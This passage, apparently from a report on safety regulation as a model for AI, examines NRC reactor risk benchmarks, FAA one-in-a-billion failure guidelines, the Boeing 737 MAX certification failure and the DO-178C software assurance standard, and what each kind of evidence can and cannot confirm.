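Regulators put the annual risk of dying in an accident at about 5 in 10,000 and of dying of cancer at about 2 in 1,000. One-tenth of 1% of each gives 5 in 10 million for a prompt death and 2 in a million for a fatal cancer. Whether a plant meets those figures depends partly on the weather and on how quickly its neighbours can leave, so regulators wanted simpler measures of the plant itself. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) calls these measures "surrogate risk objectives".

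At the benchmark rate of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years, a plant meets the cancer objective if each accident gives the average resident within ten miles less than a 2% chance of a fatal cancer. The corresponding benchmark for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away, is one in 100,000 years. At that rate, the plant meets the objective for prompt deaths if each release kills, on average, fewer than 5% of the people within a mile. A plant that meets the core-damage benchmark also meets the release benchmark if its containment fails in no more than one core-damage accident in ten.

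The commissioners called one in 10,000 "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" in 1990, and the staff proposed the release figure in 1997 for judging changes to operating plants. Neither is a legal limit. According to the NRC history, the commissioners decided in 1990 that the calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards and that staff should not impose the benchmarks as requirements. Travers (2001), the agency's executive director, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the 1986 policy also "was not a regulation." The commissioners rejected the revision he proposed and never replaced the 1986 text.

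Writers on AI policy have sometimes described the benchmark as stricter than it is. Wasil and colleagues wrote that reactor designs "must show" an expected core-damage frequency below one in 10,000 years. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give a description closer to American practice in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They observe that companies in most industries compare a product's estimated risk directly with a threshold, whereas American nuclear regulators use thresholds mainly to decide which safety measures to require.

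The benchmarks still affect decisions, even though the law doesn't require operators to meet them. The NRC can order an improvement beyond what adequate protection requires only if the improvement substantially increases safety and justifies its cost. Staff use calculated changes in core-damage frequency to help decide whether an increase is substantial. Under NRC guidance, if an existing plant's core-damage frequency is above one in 10,000, any changes its operator proposes should lower that frequency or leave it the same.

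### What a licence rests on

Traditional licensing requires a plant to cope with certain accidents, called design-basis accidents, that are assumed to happen. The NRC, in a definition reproduced by Lexaris, describes them as postulated sequences used to set requirements for safety equipment "through deterministic analyses", meaning calculations without probabilities.

In the classic case, the engineer assumes that the largest cooling pipe breaks, the plant loses outside power, and the single component whose failure would do the most damage also fails. The emergency cooling system must still keep the zirconium alloy tubes around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, about 1,200 degrees Celsius. The alloy melts at around 1,850 degrees Celsius. This safety margin allows for errors in the calculation and for materials that perform worse than expected. Other rules limit the radiation dose to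 a person at the edge of the site.

The applicant must also state principal design criteria, which set requirements for designing, manufacturing, building and testing important equipment. The standard in the NRC's general criteria, which CustomsMobile reproduces, is "reasonable assurance" that the plant can operate without undue risk to the public. Defence in depth adds independent layers of protection so that safety never depends entirely on one layer, "no matter how robust". The layers include equipment that prevents core damage, a containment in case prevention fails, and emergency plans in case the containment also fails.

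A plant that follows the regulations counts as adequately protecting the public unless new information points to a hazard that the rules missed. Its operator does not have to show that the risk is below a numerical limit. A serious weakness of this approach is that a plant can pass every design-basis analysis and still be vulnerable to an accident that those analyses left out. Three Mile Island exposed this weakness, because regulators had paid too little attention to small leaks combined with operator mistakes. Risk assessment looks for such combinations, and design-basis analysis protects against errors in the risk assessment.

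### Where one in a million comes from

The one-in-a-million figure that advocates attach to meltdowns appears in American nuclear policy, but for other events. In 1973 regulatory staff suggested it as the maximum frequency of accidents that would expose people near the site to more than a specified radiation dose. Three years later the NRC's advisory committee proposed it for an accident about as serious as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. In its 1986 policy, the NRC offered it as a guideline for large releases of radioactive material, then spent years trying to define "large". In 1993 its staff concluded that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health objectives, and the agency gave up. In Britain, according to Koessler and colleagues, a member of the public's risk of death from a plant is "broadly acceptable" if it is below one in a million per year.

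Westinghouse estimates that its AP1000 reactor, which operates in China and the U.S. state of Georgia, would suffer core damage about once in 2 million reactor-years. The estimate falls to about once in 4 million if it leaves out fires, floods and periods when the reactor is shut down. Neither figure includes earthquakes, which analysts examined separately.

| Event | Frequency per reactor-year | Status |
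|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | NRC benchmark |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | NRC benchmark |
| Core damage in new designs | 1 in 100,000 | Industry's own target |
| Large release | 1 in 1 million | 1986 guideline, never defined |
| Core damage, AP1000 | About 1 in 2 million | Calculated result |
| Large release, AP1000 | About 1 in 17 million | Calculated result |

The best new designs have a calculated meltdown risk below one in a million, but American law does not require this. Companies seeking certification for a new design must submit a risk assessment, but the NRC never set a pass mark of one in a million. In 1990 it declined to adopt even the industry's target of one in 100,000, though it applauded the companies for setting that target.

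A standard of one in 10 million is stricter still, and the AP1000's calculated core-damage frequency is five times too high to meet it. The reactor's large-release frequency does meet it, so the number makes more sense as a description of major releases from a new reactor than of meltdowns. General Electric and Hitachi's ESBWR has a lower calculated core-damage frequency, about one in 60 million for accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running. The NRC certified that design in 2014, but nobody has built one.

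Figures this small are hard to trust. The AP1000s have accumulated roughly 40 reactor-years, so a record without core damage rules out only frequencies above about one in 13 per reactor-year. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysts overlooked a flaw serious enough to damage the core once in 1,000 years, that possibility alone adds one in a million per year, twice the calculated total. Because of earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures, the NRC's advisers similarly doubted in 1980 that anybody could show with high confidence that large core melts were much rarer than one in 10,000 reactor-years. That was one reason they wanted separate requirements for containing an accident.

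### The accident record

Three accidents account for the core damage at large commercial power reactors. Three Mile Island lost one reactor in 1979, Chernobyl lost one in 1986 and Fukushima lost three in 2011. That is five reactors in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. If the three Fukushima reactors count as one accident, since the same tsunami disabled them all, the rate is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. Including three smaller partial meltdowns, at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, raises the rate to about one accident per 3,300 reactor-years.

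The record of three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is compatible with the NRC benchmark of one per 10,000. At that rate, the expected number is two, and three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time. A worldwide average of one per million reactor-years is not credible, because the chance of three accidents would then be about one in 760,000. This record is weak evidence about the AP1000, which uses gravity and natural circulation to cool the core without diesel generators, but it does show that nobody should quote a new design's calculated figure as though it described the reactors that have operated so far.

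*How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque, 2014) goes beyond a simple average of the accident record by giving recent years more weight than distant ones, because reactors and regulation change over time. With this method, Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a meltdown somewhere in the world in the following year by a factor of ten. This weighting is reasonable, but an estimate that rises tenfold after one accident was not very reliable beforehand. The estimate had fallen over 25 years without a major accident, even though the danger from tsunamis at Fukushima had not decreased during that time.

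To avoid relying on so few meltdowns, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette collected 216 nuclear accidents and incidents and measured their cost. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), they reported that such events had become less frequent but that a few extreme ones dominated the total damage. They put the chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima at 50% every 60 to 150 years. For a world fleet of about 400 reactors, that is between one in 35,000 and one in 87,000 per reactor-year. They extrapolated from the costs of a handful of disasters, so their estimate is sensitive to how one prices evacuation and lost land. But it includes harm that the NRC's goals leave out, which made up most of the harm at Fukushima.

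John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, and M. V. Ramana, a physicist at the University of British Columbia, see a deeper problem than inaccurate inputs. In *Empires built on sand* (2021), they argue that nobody could plausibly know reactors to be as extremely reliable as claimed, because nobody can run enough of them for long enough to test the claim. Confidence in it therefore depends on the judgement that analysts have found every important way a reactor can fail and every dependence between its systems, which no calculation can confirm.

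Defenders of risk assessment reply that worldwide averages overstate the present risk, because they combine very different reactors and because plants have become safer since the accidents. Chernobyl's reactor could become unstable at low power and had no full containment building, and no Western regulator would have licensed it. After Three Mile Island, American operators improved their training and control rooms, and after Fukushima the NRC ordered them to keep portable pumps and generators ready for a disaster that disables the installed ones.

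Both replies are fair, but neither includes a new estimate of the accident rate. The United States has had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a rate anywhere from one in 900 to one in 200,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors have run for more than 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without another meltdown, and by the rule of three that excludes only rates above about one in 2,000. The upgrades have probably made plants safer, but the record can't yet show by how much. Downer also pointed out in 2014 that experts can explain away each accident as the product of a bad design, a broken rule or a fault since corrected. Each explanation may be right, but if one of them always applies, no accident can count as evidence against the calculations.

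A better defence claims less for risk assessment. The method is most useful for finding weak points and comparing changes, neither of which requires an accurate total. In the worked example, an engineer learns that protecting the generators from a common cause of failure would help more than buying a third one. That conclusion holds even if the estimated frequency of power cuts is badly wrong, because the frequency multiplies the risk of every option equally. In 1988 the NRC asked every American operator to search its plant for weaknesses of this kind, and most chose to use probabilistic risk assessment, although the NRC did not require it. Downer and Ramana's objection mostly does not apply to this use, but it is a strong argument against using the total to show that a reactor is safe enough.

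### New rules in 2025 and 2026

American regulation is now starting to rely more heavily on calculated risk. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to overhaul its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also told the agency to reconsider the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation adds to cancer risk in proportion to its size. The model matters to the safety goals because analysts use it to estimate how many deaths small doses will cause. Replacing it with one that treated small doses as harmless would reduce every plant's calculated cancer risk, even if nothing at the plant changed.

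In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules developed under a 2019 law, and described it as the first new reactor licensing framework in decades. Risk assessment mostly supplements the older rules, but *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that under Part 53 it becomes central to classifying equipment and to planning for emergencies and security. Part 53 also drops the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" and refers applicants to the NRC's existing radiation standards.

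Even so, Part 53 sets no numerical limit on core damage. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets. The targets must be "acceptable to" the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety", according to *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* in the eCFR, an unofficial, continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. One member of the public asked the agency to specify a frequency of one in 10,000 and a maximum dose, arguing that applicants otherwise couldn't know what would pass. Another asked for a clearer definition of "adequate protection". The NRC refused both requests in its replies to comments. It still prefers to judge whether a plant meets its requirements as a whole. Part 53 also keeps design-basis accidents and defence in depth.

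Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One*, reported on a 553-page licensing proposal in July. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes changes the NRC proposed in September for both existing and new plants, including more use of risk information. A rule completed in October lets companies support a commercial application with test data from demonstration reactors run under the Energy or War Departments, but they must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test*, 2026). That condition is sensible because test results from one reactor are weak evidence about another that differs in an important way.

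The NRC has also narrowed the work of its advisory committee, whose members proposed the first safety goals and warned about the limits of risk calculations. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that, under a rule announced in November, the committee will focus on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman supported the change.

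Guerra and Khlaaf had criticized the executive order a year earlier. They objected that the 18-month deadline applies even to designs with no safety record, and that the order called the established radiation standards unscientific without offering a tested replacement. They also worried about the NRC's independence, because a separate order in February 2025 had placed independent agencies under White House oversight. They linked the rush to AI companies' demand for electricity. If they are right, the AI industry's growth is helping to weaken one of the systems that advocates want to copy for AI.

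Supporters of reform also have a case. One commenter on Part 53 put the cost of licensing NuScale's small reactor, which is meant to cool itself safely without outside power, at more than half a billion dollars. Rules written for large water-cooled reactors can require expensive equipment that a different design doesn't need, and a good risk assessment can show which requirements matter. The deadline doesn't by itself lower the safety standard, but it gives reviewers less time to find mistakes in the risk calculation, which Part 53 makes more important. The combination is riskiest for new designs, which have the least operating experience to correct errors.

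### Which kind of evidence supports which claim

Under the traditional rules, most of the case for licensing an American reactor is process assurance, which consists of design criteria, conservative engineering analysis, controlled manufacture, inspections and trained operators. The analysis of design-basis accidents is a little like a formal proof, because it shows that certain limits hold in every accident on a list. But it depends on measured material properties and approximate physics, and it covers only the listed accidents.

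The failure rates of pumps, valves and generators are statistical evidence. The accident record is too, but it supports claims about whole reactors only down to about one accident in several thousand reactor-years. Core-damage frequency is a modelled estimate that combines the counted failures of parts with judgements about how people will act, which failures share a cause and whether the model leaves anything out. Operating experience can roughly test an estimate of one core-damage event in 10,000 reactor-years, but not the AP1000's figure of one in 2 million. A fleet of 400 such reactors would have to run for 15,000 years without core damage to confirm that figure.

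## Aircraft systems and the one-in-a-billion failure rate

An airliner depends on many systems whose failure could kill everyone on board, including its flight controls, hydraulics, electrical power and instruments. In the United States, section 25.1309 of the aviation regulations covers most of them. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the latest revision of the rule, requires that every catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that none result from a single failure.

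The regulations define "extremely improbable" in words, as a failure condition that nobody expects to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. The figure of one in a billion per flight hour appears in the FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024). A manufacturer may use another method if it persuades the FAA that the method shows compliance. The only probability in section 25.1309 itself is one in 1,000, which applies to hidden failures.

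### Severity classes and the ban on single failures

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in and around it, whatever combination of faults produces it. For example, losing every airspeed display is one failure condition, even if a dozen combinations of faults could cause it. The FAA allows failure conditions with milder effects to occur more often.

| Severity | Typical effect | Term in the rule | Guideline per flight hour |
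|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

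Under the ban on single failures, engineers have to assume that any one part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft survives. A manufacturer can't avoid this by calculating that a valve fails once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced engineer would dismiss them, but it doesn't let manufacturers use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies. This part of the rule doesn't cover bursting engine rotors and some other dangers because other regulations do.

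Hidden failures get separate treatment because a backup that has failed unnoticed provides no protection. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical. The hidden failures that could combine with any given failure must also have a total probability of no more than one in 1,000. One pair of failures in the FAA's worked example has a combined probability of exactly one in a billion but still doesn't comply, because the hidden failure has a probability of four in 1,000.

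### Where one in a billion came from

The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused 10% of those accidents, which gave one per 10 million hours. Finally, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

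1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The FAA confirms all three steps in a historical appendix to its guidance. Only the accident rate could have come directly from counting. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the hundred failure conditions were an assumption the regulators made for convenience. The original Concorde standard set only a combined limit for all catastrophic failure conditions, of one in 10 million per hour. Adding up every hazard turned out to be "onerous and somewhat impractical", so the regulators divided the total by a hundred to get a limit for each condition. The FAA adopted this approach in *System Design Analysis* (1982) and hasn't changed the values since.

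The one-in-a-billion figure is the guideline for each catastrophic failure condition per flight hour, not the permitted risk of a crash. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet the guideline on every one and still suffer a system-caused disaster once in 3.3 million hours, on average. The figure also excludes pilot error, bad weather, sabotage and the strength of the wings. Somebody who cites one in a billion when asking for AI to be "as safe as an aircraft" is using the figure for a single type of system failure as if it covered the whole aircraft.

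A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, flies 75 million hours in total. Over that time, a single failure condition at the guideline rate has about a 7% chance of happening, which fits the definition in words reasonably well. But a hundred such conditions would produce seven or eight disasters, which no airline or regulator would tolerate. The FAA accordingly warns that its figures are not "accident-rate goals or expectations". It keeps them because aircraft designed with them, and with the rule that no single failure may cause a disaster, have proved acceptably safe in service.

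### How a manufacturer argues that it complies

The argument begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, consider what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong, and assign each failure a severity class. They rely on judgement, supported by tests or simulation where the effects are complicated. This is the most important step because the class determines how often the failure may happen, how deeply the engineers must analyse it and whether the ban on single failures applies.

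For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, engineers usually work forwards from the failure of each part to its effects, and also backwards from the disaster to its causes, using fault trees as nuclear analysts do. They take failure rates from the service history of the same or similar parts where they can. The FAA supplies probabilities for some outside events, such as one cargo fire in 25 million flights. These figures can be quite uncertain. For flight conditions that lead to a stall, the FAA lists both an older figure of one in 100,000 flights and a newer one, from a Dutch research centre, of one in 20 million.

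A simple example shows how redundancy makes one in a billion reachable. Suppose that two channels control the same function, that either is enough to fly safely, and that each fails once in 100,000 hours. The crew confirms that both work before a two-hour flight. The chance that a given channel fails during the flight is 0.00002, so the chance that both fail independently is

0.00002 × 0.00002 = 0.0000000004 per flight

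Dividing by two hours gives one in 5 billion per flight hour, comfortably better than the guideline.

Now suppose that 1% of channel failures come from a fault that disables both channels, such as water leaking onto two computers in the same compartment. Those failures alone would occur once in 10 million hours, 500 times as often as the calculated figure. To get back to one in a billion, the manufacturer would have to keep shared faults below one in 10,000 channel failures. By the rule of three, confirming that from service data would take 30,000 channel failures without a shared one. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that means 3 billion hours of operation, as many as it would take to confirm one in a billion directly. A redundant design therefore still needs an impossible amount of testing, now to show that its channels fail independently.

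Engineers examine an aircraft's design to support the claim that its redundant systems fail independently. They check each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours or that a mechanic could easily install wrongly. They consider outside threats that could hit several systems at once, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or lightning. They also look for shared mistakes in specification, manufacturing or maintenance. Identical software in both channels of a system is an obvious possible source of shared mistakes, and engineers control that risk mainly through how they develop the code rather than by assigning it a failure rate.

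The one-in-a-billion figure is a modelled estimate based on statistical evidence about parts. It also relies on a good deal of process assurance to support the claim that the parts fail independently. The calculation of average risk has an exception for failures that matter only during a short, critical phase of flight, such as landing. The FAA wants the probability of such a failure calculated per flight and then divided by one hour, so that a long cruise doesn't dilute it.

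### Engine tests and the 80,000-hour claim

Manufacturers also test aircraft physically, but for a different purpose from the calculation. The tests show that equipment works in heat, vibration and turbulence, or that a failure has the effect the engineers predicted.

Advocates sometimes confuse the two. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a public question-and-answer session in January, reports Russell as saying that aircraft engines must run continuously for 80,000 hours, or more than nine years, without failure to be certified. This is wrong, though the mistake may not be his, since the summary paraphrases him here. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Endurance test* (2025) requires at least 150 hours, which most engines complete by running a six-hour sequence 25 times. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Engine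 Harmonization Working Group* (2021), a recommendation to the FAA, backed an alternative test that also lasts 150 hours.

Running for 150 hours without a failure is very weak statistical evidence of an engine's reliability. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2% per hour, or one failure every 50 hours, which no airline would accept. The test is useful because it is harsh and because engineers can take the engine apart afterwards to look for wear. Other tests include repeated starts and stops, which are used to decide when a new engine needs its first inspection under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Engine system and component tests* (2012).

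A figure like 80,000 hours would make more sense as a failure rate in service. For example, before the FAA lets a twin-engined airliner fly routes up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport, its engine type must average no more than about one in-flight shutdown per 50,000 hours across the world fleet. Airlines accumulate those hours on routes closer to airports, with paying passengers on board. Even if every engine had to pass an 80,000-hour test, completing it without a failure would rule out only failure rates above one per 27,000 hours. Russell's broader point, that aircraft makers have to produce evidence before they sell anything, doesn't depend on the number.

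### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing did go through certification, although the summary of Russell's session says it bypassed the process to rush the aircraft to market. The aircraft's certification makes the case more troubling, because the process described above accepted a design it should have rejected.

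The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too great. MCAS took that angle from one sensor at a time. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that in both crashes a single faulty sensor led MCAS to force the nose down. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed the use of a single sensor first among the safety issues, followed by MCAS resetting itself and repeating its commands, then how far it could move the tail. Boeing had raised that limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation during development.

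MCAS relied on a single sensor that could bring down an aircraft. The ban on single failures did not rule this out, because Boeing had classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as a major failure condition, which may happen once in 100,000 hours and may result from a single failure. If Boeing had classified unintended operation as catastrophic, the ban would have ruled out the single sensor whatever its failure rate.

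The lower classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would take "immediate and appropriate" corrective action, as Shepardson (2019) reported. If pilots promptly counter the nose-down movement and switch off the motor that drives the tail, the malfunction is a nuisance. The crews in the two crashes faced several alarms at once, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that their responses didn't match the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessment. Boeing had reason to doubt those assumptions, because one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a 2012 simulator session and judged the outcome catastrophic.

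Boeing put the MCAS malfunction in the wrong class, and the accident numbers fit that error better than an error in the failure rate. By March 2019 the MAX fleet had made roughly half a million flights, or about a million flight hours. The guideline for a major condition, the class Boeing had chosen, allowed up to ten malfunctions in that time, and only three are known. Two ended in crashes, and the crew recovered from the other, which occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's flight before its crash.

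Even a small rate of human error would have made the classification unsafe. If a malfunction happens once in 100,000 hours and 99 crews in 100 deal with it correctly, it still causes a fatal accident once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the guideline rate for a catastrophic condition. Nuclear analysts would have included a probability of human error in the calculation, but the FAA doesn't consider that feasible for pilots, even in its 2024 guidance. The FAA is understandably cautious about inventing error rates, but it lets the analysis assume a rate of zero once specialists agree that the crew will recognise a problem and that the response isn't too demanding.

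The official reviews blamed both the assumptions and the oversight. The NTSB (2019) told the FAA that its guidance on pilot response did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), international regulators found that Boeing's certification documents never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (quoted by Reuters). Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) adds that Boeing didn't adequately brief regulators about the system. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* went further and described "a plan to downplay MCAS".

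Delegation made these failures harder to catch. The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. According to AIN (2019), the international panel found that the agency's "limited involvement" and poor awareness of MCAS left it unable to assess Boeing's proposals properly. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did the work. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA had also assigned too few specialists to the aircraft.

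The FAA still has good reason to delegate some of the work, because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and a regulator that duplicated their work would need a staff of similar size and skill. Ending delegation also would not have fixed the guidance, which allowed Boeing's assumption about pilots. An FAA engineer applying it faithfully might have accepted the same hazard classification. But an independent engineer who understood how MCAS had changed would have had a reason to reopen the question, and would not have answered to Boeing's managers. Delegation is most dangerous at the hazard assessment, because that one judgement determines how much scrutiny everything else receives.

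Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors. The FAA's deputy administrator told Congress that MCAS can't operate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it can operate only once unless the problem has been completely resolved. In 2020 Congress passed a law on aircraft certification, and the FAA's current guidance follows it by putting more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. If a crew might not respond in time, engineers now have to consider what would happen next and whether to change the system.

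### What the accident record can confirm

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million flights. At about two hours per flight, that is one per 12 million flight hours. The number varies a lot from year to year, and 2023 had only one fatal accident. Even so, flying is roughly ten times safer than when the British regulators assumed one severe accident per million hours.

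Fatal accidents have become so rare that the British allowance for system failures alone, one disaster in 10 million flight hours, is now slightly higher than the rate of fatal accidents from all causes. System failures must therefore cause far fewer disasters than they would if every airliner had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each at the one-in-a-billion limit. Some airliners have fewer such conditions, or most of theirs are well below the limit, and the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe probably accounts for much of the difference. The good record is strong evidence that the whole system of design, certification, training, maintenance and accident investigation works, but it can't show how much the one-in-a-billion calculation contributes.

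Service experience cannot confirm a rate of one in a billion per flight hour for a particular failure condition. That would take 3 billion flight hours without that failure, or 37 years of flying by all the world's airlines at the 2024 rate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, flying 3 million hours a year, would need 1,000 years. The same fleet could confirm the combined allowance of one in 10 million for all system failures in ten years, if none caused a disaster in that time.

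Service experience can refute a claimed failure rate much faster. If MCAS malfunctions had caused crashes at a rate of one in a billion per hour, the chance of two or more in the MAX's first million hours would have been about one in 2 million. The second crash came within five months of the first and made any claim of such a rate untenable.

Airlines also learn from failures that harm nobody. When one of two channels fails, the other keeps working and mechanics find out why the first one failed, so the industry gathers evidence about parts and shared causes of failure without waiting for crashes. Much of that evidence applies to new aircraft, because manufacturers reuse designs and change them slowly. Downer, who doubts that anyone can calculate how safe a reactor is, thinks this is why people can know more about how reliable airliners are. The FAA relies on a similar argument when it accepts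 a good service record in place of a calculation for simple, conventional systems that closely resemble existing ones. Fifty years of experience with the 737 provided good evidence about the parts that Boeing kept in the MAX, but almost none about MCAS.

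## Software and neural networks in aircraft

A software error can bring down an airliner, just as a broken valve can, but engineers have no software failure rate to enter in the one-in-a-billion calculation. They can count how often valves of the same kind wear out or crack. Software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it is present in every copy from the first day but does harm only when a flight produces the conditions that expose it.

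The conditions that trigger a software fault arise more or less at random, so a program in service has a kind of failure rate, as the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The rate depends as much on the program's surroundings as on the program itself, and it can be extremely low. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

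Rare faults can still hurt people. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying to Perth pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people. A faulty sensor unit had sent bursts of false readings in a pattern that the flight-control software failed to filter out. Australian investigators knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours of A330s and A340s.

The aviation industry controls how developers write and check software, rather than asking them to calculate how often it will fail. The main standard is DO-178C. RTCA, an American standards body, published the first version in 1982 and the current one in 2011, together with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) quotes the standard's warning that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". The standard gives no guidance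 on predicting reliability from measurements of how developers wrote the code, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

### What DO-178C requires

FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C, which is not itself a regulation, as one way to comply with the rules. A developer who chooses it has to follow it in full. DO-178C consists of objectives, activities for achieving them, and descriptions of the evidence that the developer has met them. Developers may not skip an objective, but they may substitute other activities if the regulator agrees.

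The number of objectives depends on the software's level, which follows from the worst effect that an error could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement and decision, and each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
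| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements, with no target for code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Much of the work consists of tracing requirements to code and tests. Engineers derive the software's requirements from what the whole system must do, break those into more detailed requirements, and write code for each. Testers write tests from the requirements. At the higher levels, anyone should be able to pick a line of code and find the requirement it serves, or pick a requirement and find its code and tests. This exposes functions that are missing because a requirement has no code, as well as code that serves no requirement, which the developer has to justify or remove. If programmers add a requirement of their own, they must send it to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system.

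DO-178C also requires independence for some objectives, especially at levels A and B. This means someone other than the author must check the work, because people reading their own code tend to see what they meant to write.

For level A, testers must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose that software permits reverse thrust if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the left or the right main wheels are on the ground. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for coverage.

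| Test | Lever pulled | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Permitted |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Blocked |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Permitted |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheels. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" between the two sets of wheels, tests 1 and 4 would have exposed the mistake. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so twenty conditions can take as few as 21 tests instead of about a million.

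Coverage tests cannot show that a requirement is right. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two people died. Its software blocked reverse thrust until both main landing-gear legs had taken the aircraft's weight, but the right wheels touched down about nine seconds before the left. The software met its requirements, and a full set of coverage tests would have confirmed that.

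In *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), C. Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon of NASA tried to write out the reasoning that connects all these objectives to safety. They found that the case for safety in DO-178C is based entirely on correctness. The reasoning is that software is safe if its requirements include everything needed for safety and it meets them. Other engineers, in a separate process, have to supply good requirements and assign the right level. If they assign level D to software whose failure could be catastrophic, critical errors are more likely to go undetected. Boeing made this kind of mistake when it classified MCAS.

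Holloway and Graydon also looked for the reasons behind individual objectives, and in many cases found none in the standard or its supporting documents. The experts who wrote DO-178C agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less about why, and least about which objectives belonged at which level. This is a problem for anyone who wants to adapt the standard to a different technology, because nobody can say how much safety would be lost by omitting or changing an objective.

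### Three billion hours

Testing alone cannot feasibly confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. Doing so at 95% confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

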